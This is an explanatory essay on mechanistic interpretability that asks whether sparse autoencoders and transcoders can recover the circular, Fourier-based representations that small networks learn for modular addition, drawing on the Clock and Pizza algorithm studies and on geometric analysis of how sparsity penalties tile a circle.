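# Can sparse dictionary methods recover computations that use circular representations?

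## What sparse dictionaries assume, and what modular addition is

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a trained neural network to try to work out what procedure it follows to produce its outputs. One of their standard tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites those numbers as a short list of active items from a large learned dictionary. Many of the items match something a person can name. For example, *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of notes by Anthropic's interpretability team, mentions items for individual neighbourhoods of San Francisco.

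Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are poorly suited to circular representations. A network that has learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, can represent each number as a position on a circle and add by rotating. An SAE trained on that network's activations describes each activation with a small set of active features, each with its own strength. Whether someone could identify the rotation from these features alone depends on the test. The features may contain enough information to reconstruct the circle exactly, yet look like unrelated detectors to a person who inspects them one at a time. An adder built from the features may also produce correct sums without using rotation.

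### Inside a network

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. At any point in the network, its state for one input is a vector, an ordered list of numbers, called the activation. We can picture the activation as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. A typical layer multiplies this vector by a matrix of learned weights and then applies a simple non-linear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

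Most language models are transformers, which read text in short pieces called tokens. Each transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time. The MLP multiplies the activation by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to every entry, and multiplies the result by another matrix. The entries between the two matrices are its neurons. Attention and the MLP each add their output to a running vector called the residual stream, which at any depth is the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier parts (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*).

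Examining neurons one at a time reveals little about a network, because one neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer language model that responded to Korean text, academic citations, web requests and English dialogue.

### The linear representation hypothesis and superposition

SAEs are based on the idea that the meaningful units are directions in activation space, which need not line up with neurons. This is the linear representation hypothesis, which *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) splits into two parts. The first is that each feature (roughly, a property of the input that the network represents) lies along a single line, so only its strength can vary. The second is that the activation is a sum of such features,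 with only a few present at once.

Features with strengths f₁, f₂, … and directions d₁, d₂, … produce the activation f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, the definition used in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). The strengths can be arbitrarily complicated functions of the input, but the activation is linear in the strengths.

After the work of Engels and colleagues, Chris Olah of Anthropic wrote that the 2022 definition of the hypothesis had conflated two claims: that features are one-dimensional, and that features add and scale in the ordinary mathematical way. He thought the additive claim was much deeper, and expected most interpretability work to carry over to multidimensional features with little change. A circle can satisfy the additive claim, because it lies in a plane and whatever happens in that plane adds to the rest of the activation, but it fails the one-dimensional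 claim. Olah pictures such a feature as a continuous family of rays, one through each point of the curve, with no ray more basic than its neighbours, whereas an SAE has only a finite number of directions to represent them.

A space of d dimensions holds only d mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model seems to represent far more properties than that. The proposed explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them almost perpendicular directions. Because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, each active feature interferes slightly with others. This interference stays low if every feature is absent from most inputs, since few are then active together. Elhage and colleagues showed this in very small networks. When they forced five features through two dimensions and the features were always present, the network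 kept the two most important and dropped the other three. As they made the features rarer, the network began to store more of them, in directions that were not all perpendicular.

Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) state the whole hypothesis compactly in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*. In their version, an activation is close to a sum of at most k unit-length directions from a dictionary. The dictionary contains many more directions than the activation has dimensions, k is much smaller than the size of the dictionary, and no two directions overlap by more than a small amount. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) adopts this definition only as a working assumption, arguing that dictionary learning of any kind needs one.

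### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If activations do have this form, one can try to run the construction backwards and recover the directions from a large sample of activations. An SAE does this with an encoder and a decoder. For an activation x, the encoder computes a code

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c),

and the decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum,

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ.

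Here E is a learned matrix, b and c are learned offsets, and each dᵢ is an atom, one learned direction of the dictionary. The code z lists how much of each atom to use. Researchers also use the word "feature" for an atom together with the inputs that activate it, which can mislead because the atoms may not match the network's own features. Dictionaries can be large. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained one with 16 million atoms on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024).

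Training adjusts all these quantities to make the following loss small on average:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ).

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error, and the right-hand term is the sparsity penalty. λ sets how much error is acceptable in exchange for a sparser code. Without some limit on activity, the problem would have no unique solution, because with more atoms than dimensions, many different codes can reconstruct the same activation. The loss does not depend on what the network does with x afterwards, so, as Bricken and colleagues point out, the downstream effects can serve as a check on the features.

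The sum of the coefficients in this penalty is the L1 norm, since the ReLU has already removed any negative values. This penalty is known to shrink the coefficients. Suppose that a single unit-length atom is the right explanation of x and that its true strength is a. The loss is then (a − z)² + λz, and as long as a is larger than λ/2, its minimum is at z = a − λ/2, which is less than a. Two later designs avoid this shrinkage. A TopK SAE, which Gao and colleagues use, keeps the k largest entries of the code, sets the others to zero and needs no penalty. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes the JumpReLU SAE, in which every atom has its own learned threshold. Values below the threshold become zero, and values above it pass through unchanged. Its penalty is L0, the number of non-zero coefficients. On activations from Google's Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU dictionaries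 reconstructed the activations at least as well as TopK ones at equal sparsity, and randomly chosen features from the two were about equally easy to interpret.

However, the choice between these designs affects how well a dictionary handles concepts of different shapes. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives the region of activation space in which an atom can be active under each design. This region is everything on one side of a flat boundary for ReLU and JumpReLU, and a wedge for TopK. TopK also uses k atoms for every input, however many dimensions the input's concepts need. The paper lists weekdays arranged in a circle among the concepts that flat boundaries separate badly.

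A transcoder has the same equations as an SAE but is trained to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input. The error term becomes ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖², where TC(x) is the transcoder's prediction. A transcoder can therefore replace the MLP, whereas an SAE re-describes a state of the network. Dunefsky and colleagues wanted this because it makes connections between layers easier to interpret. Along the direct path between two transcoder atoms, the earlier atom's influence on the later one is its activity multiplied by a number that depends only on the weights, not on the input. Transcoder features were also no harder to interpret than SAE features. In a blind comparison on the model Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features. But a transcoder learns only from inputs and outputs, and many different procedures can produce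 the same outputs from the same inputs.

### How researchers score a dictionary

L0, averaged over many inputs, measures how short the lists are. Variance explained measures how accurate the reconstruction is. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the reconstruction's squared error to the squared error from always guessing the average activation. Researchers also put the reconstruction back into the network and measure how much worse its predictions become. These figures can make a reconstruction look better than it is. When Gao and colleagues put reconstructions from their 16-million-atom dictionary into GPT-4, they recovered 98.2% of the loss, on a scale where deleting the activation counts as zero. But with the same substitution, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth as much computing power.

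To work out what an atom means, a person or a language model reads the inputs that activate it most and writes a label. The label is then tested by using it to predict where the atom will be active. Labels can easily be too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet an earlier automated method gave the explanation "stop" a high score.

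These scores all evaluate either the whole reconstruction or individual atoms. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) argues that an SAE with good reconstruction must have preserved the geometry of the activations, and that the open question is whether it has arranged that geometry in a usable form. A circle is described jointly by a group of atoms, and no standard score identifies such groups.

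### Modular addition on a clock face

Modular addition is addition that wraps around at a fixed number p, the modulus. The result is the remainder when the ordinary sum is divided by p. On a 12-hour clock, p is 12. Since 5 + 9 = 14, which leaves a remainder of 2, nine hours after five o'clock is two o'clock.

Adding angles wraps the sum without any division. Each hour on a clock is a twelfth of a full turn, or 30 degrees, so 5 is 150 degrees from the top of the dial and 9 is at 270. Together they make 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, the position of 2.

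The general rule places a value a at an angle of 360 × k × a / p degrees, where the whole number k is the frequency, the number of turns the representation makes as a runs from 0 to p. The ordinary clock has frequency 1. At frequency 5, each hour is worth 150 degrees and the hours appear on the dial in a scrambled order, but adding the angles still works. For example, 5 is at 30 degrees (after two full turns) and 9 is at 270, and their total of 300 degrees is the position of 2, which is 5 + 9 on a clock. Several earlier studies that Engels and colleagues review found that small networks that learn modular addition well form circles of this kind.

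A network can store an angle as two numbers, its cosine and sine. For a clock hand of length 1, with angles measured clockwise from the top, the cosine is the height of the hand's tip above the centre and the sine is its distance to the right. Five o'clock is then (−0.87, 0.5), and two o'clock is (0.5, 0.87).

The cosine and sine make poor sparse features. On a clock, the cosine is zero only at 3 and 9 and the sine only at 12 and 6, so both are non-zero at the other eight hours. They are even less sparse with an odd prime modulus, where the cosine is never zero and the sine is zero only for the value 0. In a language model, the circle may be inactive on most text, but when it is active, both coordinates tend to be non-zero.

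The sine and cosine are also not independent. Their squares always sum to 1, so a cosine of 0.5 leaves only two possible values for the sine, 0.87 and −0.87. A check for correlation would miss this dependence, because their product averages to zero over the twelve hours. Choosing different axes does not help, because the circle looks much the same from every side. Engels and colleagues call such a feature irreducible, meaning that no rotation or shift splits it into simpler parts.

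The sparsity penalty assumes the opposite. Mencattini and colleagues explain that minimising an SAE's loss amounts to finding the most probable code under a prior, a probability assigned to codes in advance, which falls off exponentially with the penalty. They are concerned with neighbouring patches of an image, whose codes this prior treats as independent. The same arithmetic applies to the coefficients within a single code when the penalty is L1. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the prior treats the coefficients as independent, each with zero as its most likely value.

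A dictionary can meet that expectation on a clock face with twelve atoms, one pointing at each hour. Its L0 would be 1, it could explain all of the variance, and each atom would have a clear label such as "seven o'clock". A dictionary could get the same scores on a network that stored the twelve hours in random directions instead of on a circle.

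## How trained networks add by rotating points on circles

To check a dictionary against a computation, researchers need a network whose procedure they already know. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) provided one in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113 and recovered its procedure from the weights.

The network reads three tokens (a, b and an equals sign) and gives its answer at the equals sign. It has one layer, with a 128-dimensional residual stream, 512 MLP neurons and four attention heads, which run the attention mechanism in parallel with separate weights. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorised those pairs within about 1,400 passes through the data but answered the other pairs correctly only after about 10,000, a delay called grokking. For most of the delay,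 the loss (the error that training reduces) stayed flat on both sets of pairs while a method based on rotation gradually replaced the memorised answers.

### The algorithm for p = 113

The network learns a starting vector for each number, called its embedding, which contains the cosine and sine of the number's angle at several frequencies. At frequency k, each step covers an angle of w = 2πk/113 radians, so the number a sits at angle wa. There are 56 distinct frequencies, because k and 113 − k give mirror-image circles. This network relies on five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

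To add two numbers, the network has to get from the angles wa and wb to the angle w(a + b). It holds only cosines and sines, which cannot simply be added, but two standard identities give the result:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

For example, 50 + 80 = 130, which is 17 modulo 113. At frequency 14, 50 has cosine 0.34 and sine 0.94, and 80 has cosine 0.85 and sine −0.53. The angle-addition identities give a cosine of 0.34 × 0.85 + 0.94 × 0.53 = 0.79 and a sine of 0.94 × 0.85 − 0.34 × 0.53 = 0.62, which are the coordinates of 17 on the same circle.

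The network must then turn this point into an answer. It gives every candidate c from 0 to 112 a score, called a logit, and the highest score wins. At one frequency the score is

cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c)),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct sum. For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so fixed weights can do this step. The final score adds up the cosines from all five frequencies.

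Multiplication is the difficult part, since a matrix can only form weighted sums of its inputs. Attention offers one way to do it. At the equals sign, each head outputs a weighted average of a vector from a and a vector from b, and the weights themselves depend on a and b. Write x for cos(wa) and y for cos(wb). Nanda and colleagues found that the weight on a is close to ½ + α(x − y) plus a similar term in the sines, where α is a constant. A formula of this kind explained about 98% to 99% of the variance in each head's weights. If the head passes on the cosines, then, leaving out the sine term, its output is

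(½ + α(x − y))x + (½ − α(x − y))y = ½(x + y) + α(x² − 2xy + y²),

and this contains the product xy that the identities need.

Only two of the four heads work this way, one at frequency 35 and one at frequency 52. The other two have attention patterns that cancel each other, and seem only to amplify the embedding. By elimination, the products at frequencies 14, 41 and 42 must come from the MLP.

### Why several frequencies help

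With one frequency, the right answer would score only slightly higher than the highest-scoring wrong answers. It scores 1 and they score cos(2π/113), a difference of about 0.0015. At frequency 14, these wrong answers are 8 steps to either side of the right one, because 14 × 8 = 112, one short of 113. In the example above, they are 9 and 25.

A second frequency rules out the candidates eight steps away. At frequency 35, eight steps make almost half a turn, so their cosine is −0.99. Candidates 16 steps away are harder to rule out, since they score 0.994 at frequency 14 and 0.961 at frequency 35, but their cosine is negative at frequency 52. If the five cosines have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the next-highest candidate, 16 steps away, scores about 2.6. A network with one frequency could also widen the right answer's lead by making its weights very large, but Nanda and colleagues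 trained with weight decay, which penalizes large weights.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) describes this elimination as an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, the classical result that a number can be identified from its remainders under several suitable divisors. Each frequency narrows the answer to a group of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and the right answer is in every group. In one network for p = 59, for example, a neuron of frequency 15 that responds strongly to a number also responds strongly to the numbers 4 steps away, because 59/15 is about 3.93.

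### The evidence from weights and from interventions

Nanda and colleagues first examined the network's periodic structure. They used a Fourier transform to rewrite the embeddings as a sum of waves, and found sizeable waves at only six frequencies. Later parts of the network make significant use of five of these. The attention weights and neuron activations they plotted also rise and fall periodically as a and b change.

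Further evidence comes from the matrix that turns the 512 neuron values into 113 scores. Its rank could be as high as 113 but is approximately 10, so the scores depend on about ten directions in neuron space, a cosine and a sine direction for each of the five frequencies. Subtracting those ten leaves less than 0.55% of the matrix's norm (its overall size). When Nanda and colleagues projected the neuron activations onto each of the ten directions, a single multiple of cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) explained 93.2% to 98.2% of the variance. The sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the scores.

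Most neurons correspond to one frequency. For 433 of the 512, a formula with sines, cosines and their pairwise products at a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance. Their output weights are also concentrated at that frequency. For instance, the 44 neurons of frequency 14 contribute to the scores almost entirely through a cosine and a sine at frequency 14.

A close fit still leaves open whether the network depends on the fitted part. So Nanda and colleagues intervened, either replacing a component with its formula or deleting what the formula leaves out, and measured the loss again:

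| Change to the network | Loss afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their fitted formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) parts of those formulas | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neuron activations | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Delete the ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |
| Delete every other frequency from the scores | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |

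Random guessing among 113 answers would give a loss of about 4.7, so the network without its ten directions did worse than chance. Several of the other changes lowered the loss, which suggests they removed leftover noise. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably. Four more networks with different random starting weights showed the same pattern, with three or four frequencies each, though the frequencies differed between networks.

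These tests show what enters and leaves the MLP, but they give less evidence of how its 512 ReLUs turn separate cosines of a and b into a cosine of the sum. The explanation came from studying networks without the multiplication that attention provides.

### Clock and Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the procedure above the Clock algorithm. They then trained a transformer for p = 59 with constant attention, so that a and b always received the same weight. Such a network can add the two embeddings but cannot multiply them. It still learned the task, using a method they called the Pizza algorithm.

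The Pizza algorithm starts from the midpoint between two points on the circle. On a clock face, 5 is at 150 degrees and 9 is at 270. Their midpoint is in the direction of 210 degrees, halfway from the centre to the rim. Doubling 210 gives 420 degrees, or 60, which is the position of 2, and 5 + 9 is 2 on a clock. The midpoint of 3 and 11, which also add up to 2, lies in the opposite direction, at 30 degrees, and doubling that also gives 60. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. The points closer to that line than to any other sum's line form two opposite slices of the disc, which give the algorithm its name.

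In symbols, the midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The bracketed term gives half the angle of the sum, and the factor in front sets the distance from the centre. After the MLP doubles the angle, the score for candidate c is |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)). The Clock's score is cos(w(a + b − c)), without the factor that depends on a − b.

That factor is a weakness because it shrinks to zero for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 4 and 10 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 5 and 11, although the first pair adds up to 2 and the second to 4. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close, so their scores are small.

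Zhong and colleagues used this dependence on a − b to distinguish the algorithms. When they reduced the constant-attention network's embeddings to a single circle, its overall accuracy fell to 32.8%, with zero accuracy at particular values of a − b. With three circles, its overall accuracy was 91.4%. Under the same treatment, the ordinary-attention network's accuracy did not vary with a − b, and it reached 100% with three circles. In the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores on each isolated circle, and the Clock formula explained about 75%.

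The constant-attention network also partly compensates for opposite pairs by using a second circle. For each main circle, its embedding contains another at twice the frequency. Two numbers half a turn apart on the main circle are a full turn apart on the second, so they coincide and their midpoint is as far from the centre as possible. This midpoint lies directly opposite the angle w(a + b). On a clock face, for example, 4 and 10 both land at 240 degrees on the second circle, while their sum, 2, is at 60 degrees on the main one. The network therefore uses this midpoint with its sign reversed and does not need to double the angle.

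Zhong and colleagues also trained networks that mixed constant and ordinary attention in varying proportions. Most were Clock-like when the share of ordinary attention was high and Pizza-like when it was low. The boundary was fairly sharp, and it moved as the networks became wider. But after several attempts, the researchers also obtained a Pizza from a network of width 1,024 with fully ordinary attention.

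### The Pizza integral

Zhong and colleagues had run every input to check that the MLP doubles the angle. They had also noticed that |cos t| − |sin t| approximates cos 2t to within about 0.17. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained how the whole layer produces a much better approximation.

Write θ for w(a + b), the angle that the network needs. The midpoint supplies θ/2. Suppose that the MLP has many neurons at this frequency, each with its own phase φ, an angle that shifts its wave. A neuron responds according to cos(θ/2 + φ), and its output weight is proportional to cos 2φ. If we use the absolute value as the non-linear function and let the number of neurons grow until the phases fill a full turn, the sum over neurons becomes the integral

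∫ |cos(θ/2 + φ)| cos 2φ dφ, for φ from −π to π.

To evaluate it, set u = θ/2 + φ. Then 2φ = 2u − θ, and

cos 2φ = cos 2u cos θ + sin 2u sin θ.

The sine term contributes nothing, because |cos u| is the same at u and −u while sin 2u changes sign. This leaves cos θ multiplied by the integral of |cos u| cos 2u over a full turn. That is twice its integral from −π/2 to π/2, where cos u is never negative. There, cos u cos 2u equals ½(cos 3u + cos u), whose integral is ½(−2/3 + 2) = 2/3. Doubling it gives

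∫ |cos(θ/2 + φ)| cos 2φ dφ = (4/3) cos θ.

The integral turns the half-angle into the full angle. The trained networks use ReLU, which equals half the input plus half its absolute value. The half-input term integrates to zero, so the result is (2/3) cos θ. With an output weight of cos(wc + 2φ), the same calculation gives (2/3) cos(w(a + b − c)), the score for candidate c. The distance factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| multiplies every neuron equally, so it multiplies the score too.

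A real MLP has finitely many neurons, and each contributes one rectangle to the estimate of the area under the curve. The rectangle's height is the value of the integrand at the neuron's phase, and the neuron's weights set its width. Zhong's approximation |cos t| − |sin t| amounts to using two rectangles, at phases of 0 and 90 degrees.

The weights fit this account closely. In the main network that Yip and colleagues studied, the output phase at frequency 12 is almost exactly twice the input phase. The neurons' phases are roughly uniform around the circle, with an average gap of 0.054 radians, or about 116 gaps in a full turn. They found the same structure in another 150 transformers. They also used the integral to derive meaningful limits on the MLP's error for all inputs from its weights, without running the network on every pair, which would not be possible with a description that only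 matched the outputs.

### Neurons as voters

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found a similar mechanism in a simpler network without attention. The network has 512 neurons and was trained on all 529 input pairs for addition modulo 23. Each neuron's input and output weights follow cosines at a single frequency, and the output phase is again twice the input phase. The neurons cover all 11 available frequencies about equally, whereas the transformers of Nanda and colleagues used only a few.

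He and colleagues describe the neurons as casting noisy votes. For a network that squares its inputs instead of applying ReLU, they show that one neuron adds to the score of candidate c an amount proportional to

cos²(w(a − b)/2) × [cos(w(a + b − c)) + 2cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φ)].

The first cosine in the brackets is largest at the correct sum. The other two depend on the neuron's phase φ and can raise the scores of wrong answers. When the phases are evenly spread, those two cancel across the neurons of a frequency and the first adds up. The factor in front does not contain φ, so spreading the phases does not remove it. Summed over all frequencies, it produces false peaks at 2a and 2b. For 3 + 7 modulo 23, the correct answer 10 scores 10.5 on a suitable scale, the false peaks at 6 and 14 score 4.75, and all other candidates score −1.

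He and colleagues also trained a network with ReLU and then replaced ReLU with other functions without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value, the square and the fourth power. It fell to 4.1% with the identity function, which leaves its input unchanged, and to 3.6% with the cube, both close to the accuracy of guessing among 23 answers. This pattern agrees with the integral, where only the absolute-value half of ReLU contributes. It also makes the Clock's multiplication seem less special, since squaring the sum of two cosines produces a term containing their product.

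The theory of He and colleagues also suggests why different networks end up with different frequencies. Each neuron begins with small random amounts of all frequencies. The frequency whose output phase starts closest to double its input phase tends to grow fastest and dominate the neuron.

### Are Clock and Pizza different algorithms?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that Clock and Pizza networks represent the problem in equivalent ways. They look at what enters the first layer's neurons before the ReLU. In both kinds of network, each neuron's input is close to

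cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂),

with one phase for each number. If the two phases are equal in every neuron of a frequency, then together the neurons hold only the sum of the two points on the circle. Plotted for all pairs, these sums fill a disc, as the Pizza's midpoints do. If the phases are unrelated, the neurons keep both points separately, and the plot is a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Adding the two points turns the torus into the disc. Neurons of this form cannot produce the circle of angles w(a + b) that the Clock algorithm is supposed to deliver to the MLP.

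Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined a Clock and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance in each group of neurons they plotted, and both plots were discs. A network that received the two embeddings side by side gave a torus. The team then trained 703 networks of each architecture and recorded which pair (a, b) activated each neuron most. These pairs clustered around a = b with both constant and ordinary attention. On a measure of the distance between distributions, these two architectures were about 0.02 to 0.03 apart, and both were at least 0.17 from the side-by-side network.

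However, the small difference between the two architectures is statistically significant. One of Zhong and colleagues' measures compares how the scores respond to small changes in the embedding of a with how they respond to small changes in the embedding of b. In the larger sample, it still separated the architectures considerably, although their ranges overlapped. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also report that some neurons in the networks with ordinary attention respond directly to the sum, and they describe attention there as a weak non-linearity. That fits the two multiplying heads in the network for p = 113. The neurons with product terms in that network don't contradict this either, because Nanda and colleagues fitted them after the ReLU, which itself creates such terms.

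The shared geometry therefore looks well established for the input to the first layer of neurons, but the strict claim that attention makes no difference does not look well established. Clock and Pizza are better described as two ends of a range. Yip and colleagues had already found Pizza networks whose scores were closer to the Clock's than expected, and traced this to the extra circles at double frequency.

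### One plane for each frequency

In all of these accounts, the network computes in planes, one for each frequency. In the network for p = 113, the ten directions that determine the scores form five planes, and the sum a + b appears in each as a point at angle w(a + b). The accounts differ on how the network forms that point and how much its distance from the centre depends on a − b. The torus keeps a and b separate, so it needs two planes per frequency, but it still leads to a single circle for the sum.

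A circle is symmetric under rotation, so no direction in its plane has a special role. Dozens of neurons share a plane, with phases spread around the full circle, and the answer comes from the sum of their outputs, so the neurons don't divide the plane into meaningful parts either.

Some networks solve the task without circles of this kind. Zhong and colleagues counted a network as circular if the four main components of its embedding were almost pure waves. Only 34% of their accurate one-layer transformers met this strict standard, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others had embeddings along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues did not analyze in detail how those networks add.

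## What a sparsity penalty does to a circle, in theory

An SAE represents a circle using atoms that point in particular directions in the circle's plane, and a simple case shows which directions the sparsity penalty favours. Suppose an SAE receives only points from one circle of radius 1 centred at the origin, with all angles equally common. The calculation in the next subsection is plane geometry and does not come from a published source.

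### A ring of atoms around one circle

Each atom has length 1, no coefficient can be negative, and for now the offset b is zero. Two atoms cannot rebuild the circle because their non-negative combinations reach only the wedge between them. That wedge is narrower than half a turn, so they miss more than half of the circle. Three atoms spaced 120 degrees apart are enough, because their three wedges fill the plane, and each point needs only the two atoms on either side of it. The same is true of any larger ring of n evenly spaced atoms.

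If the SAE may use only one atom at a time, the best choice is the nearest one. For a point at an angle δ from that atom, the best coefficient is cos δ, which leaves a squared error of sin²δ. The angle δ ranges evenly from −π/n to π/n, so the average error is

½(1 − sin(2π/n)/(2π/n)).

This is also the unexplained share of the variance, since the points have an average squared length of 1.

With two neighbouring atoms active, the reconstruction is exact, and only the size of the coefficients is left to compare. Write β for the angle 2π/n between neighbours. A point at an angle φ past one atom has the coefficients sin(β − φ)/sin β and sin φ/sin β. They add up to

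cos(φ − β/2)/cos(β/2).

This sum is the L1 penalty. It equals 1 for a point on an atom, rises to 1/cos(π/n) midway between two adjacent atoms, and averages tan(π/n)/(π/n) over the circle.

| Atoms in the ring | Variance unexplained with one active | L1 midway between atoms, two active | Average L1, two active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 2.00 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 18% | 1.41 | 1.27 |
| 7 | 6.5% | 1.11 | 1.07 |
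| 12 | 2.3% | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| 24 | 0.6% | 1.01 | 1.01 |

Each coefficient is the length of a step along one atom, and together the steps lead from the origin to the point. The shortest route is a straight line of length 1. In a finer ring, the two available directions lie closer to that line, so the total length of the steps, which is the L1 norm of the coefficients, falls towards 1. An L1 penalty therefore favours ever finer tiling, in which different atoms respond to different stretches of the circle.

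However, the gain from adding atoms shrinks quickly. The unexplained variance with one active atom and the amount by which the average L1 exceeds 1 are both roughly 3.3/n² for large n, so doubling the number of atoms removes about three quarters of each. Going from 12 atoms to 24 reduces the penalty by less than 2%. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports the same small gain in trained SAEs with an L1 penalty and 4, 8 or 24 atoms. The paper raises the concern that a dictionary might use atoms for small gains like this at the expense of rarer features.

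Other sparsity rules have slightly different effects. With an L0 penalty of λ for each active atom, a second atom lowers the total loss only where sin²δ is greater than λ. Adding atoms to the ring brings more points close enough to an atom to need just one, so this penalty also favours tiling. A TopK SAE with k = 2 can reconstruct the circle exactly with three atoms, so a fourth adds nothing. But in a dictionary for a whole language model, all the concepts in an input share the k active atoms, so using one atom for the circle instead of two still has some benefit.

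These figures assume that the SAE finds the best code for every point. A real encoder computes each coefficient from one weighted sum followed by a ReLU, so on a circle the coefficient is the part of a cosine wave that rises above some threshold. For four atoms at right angles, this gives the best code, which consists of the positive and negative parts of the two coordinates. For other rings, the encoder cannot match the two-neighbour code, so either more atoms overlap or a small error remains. The L1 is still lower when each atom is active over a narrower range. In a ring of very many atoms, the average L1 is 1.27 if each atom is active up to 90 degrees either side of its own direction, 1.12 if the limit is 60 degrees, and 1.03 if it is 30.

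Rotating all the atoms by the same angle leaves every error and every penalty unchanged, so two training runs can return equally good dictionaries with no atom in common. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this freedom explains some of the instability that researchers have found when they train an SAE twice on the same activations. There is less freedom if the circle consists of twelve separate points, like the hours on a clock face, because twelve atoms need only one active atom per input if they point at the hours, but two if they point at the half-hours.

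With the offset b, two atoms are enough. Place them along the two axes and set b to (−1, −1). The point at angle θ then has the coefficients 1 + cos θ and 1 + sin θ, which are never negative. Both atoms are active at almost every angle, and the average L1 is 2, the lowest possible with two atoms and no error. Engels and colleagues found a solution of this type when they trained an SAE with only two atoms on a circle. This solution works less well for a circle that is absent from most inputs. The decoder adds b to every reconstruction, so when the circle is absent, both atoms must be active to cancel the offset.

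### When a circle counts as a single feature

The ring calculation assumes that the circle is a single feature, which an SAE then splits. But a two-dimensional feature might be just two ordinary features that often occur together. Engels and colleagues defined irreducible features to distinguish these cases.

They define a feature as a function that assigns a vector to each input in the subset where the feature is active. A feature is reducible if, after some rotation and shift, its vector splits into two parts, a and b, that make it separable, a mixture, or both. It is separable if a and b are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Their example is the latitude and longitude of place names, which occur together but don't depend on each other. It is a mixture if its distribution is a sum of two pieces that do not overlap, one of which has fewer dimensions because b is zero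 there. Their example is the breed of a dog, if each breed has its own direction and only one breed is present at a time.

Real activations rarely meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues also define two indices. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations:

S(f) = min I(a; b).

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and is zero if they are independent. A low index therefore suggests a separable feature. For a perfect circle, every rotation gives the same value, which is infinite in principle because the cosine determines the sine up to its sign. In practice, Engels and colleagues estimate the index by sorting the points into a 40 by 40 grid at each of 1,000 angles, which keeps the estimate finite.

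The ε-mixture index is the largest share of the feature's points that fit into a narrow straight band:

M(f) = max P(|v·f + c| < ε√E[(v·f + c)²]).

The maximum is over directions v and shifts c, and ε sets the width of the band relative to the typical size of v·f + c. A high index suggests a mixture. With ε = 0.1, points spread evenly around a circle have an index of about 22%, reached when the band lies along one edge of the circle. Two crossing lines, each holding half of the points, have an index of at least 50%.

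The strict definition suits a continuous circle better than a few isolated points. A straight line can pass through two of seven points on a circle, so if each weekday were represented by a single exact point, the seven weekdays would technically be a mixture, with an index of at least 2/7, or 29%. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions are purely statistical and that relaxing them leaves a "possibly subjective" degree of reducibility.

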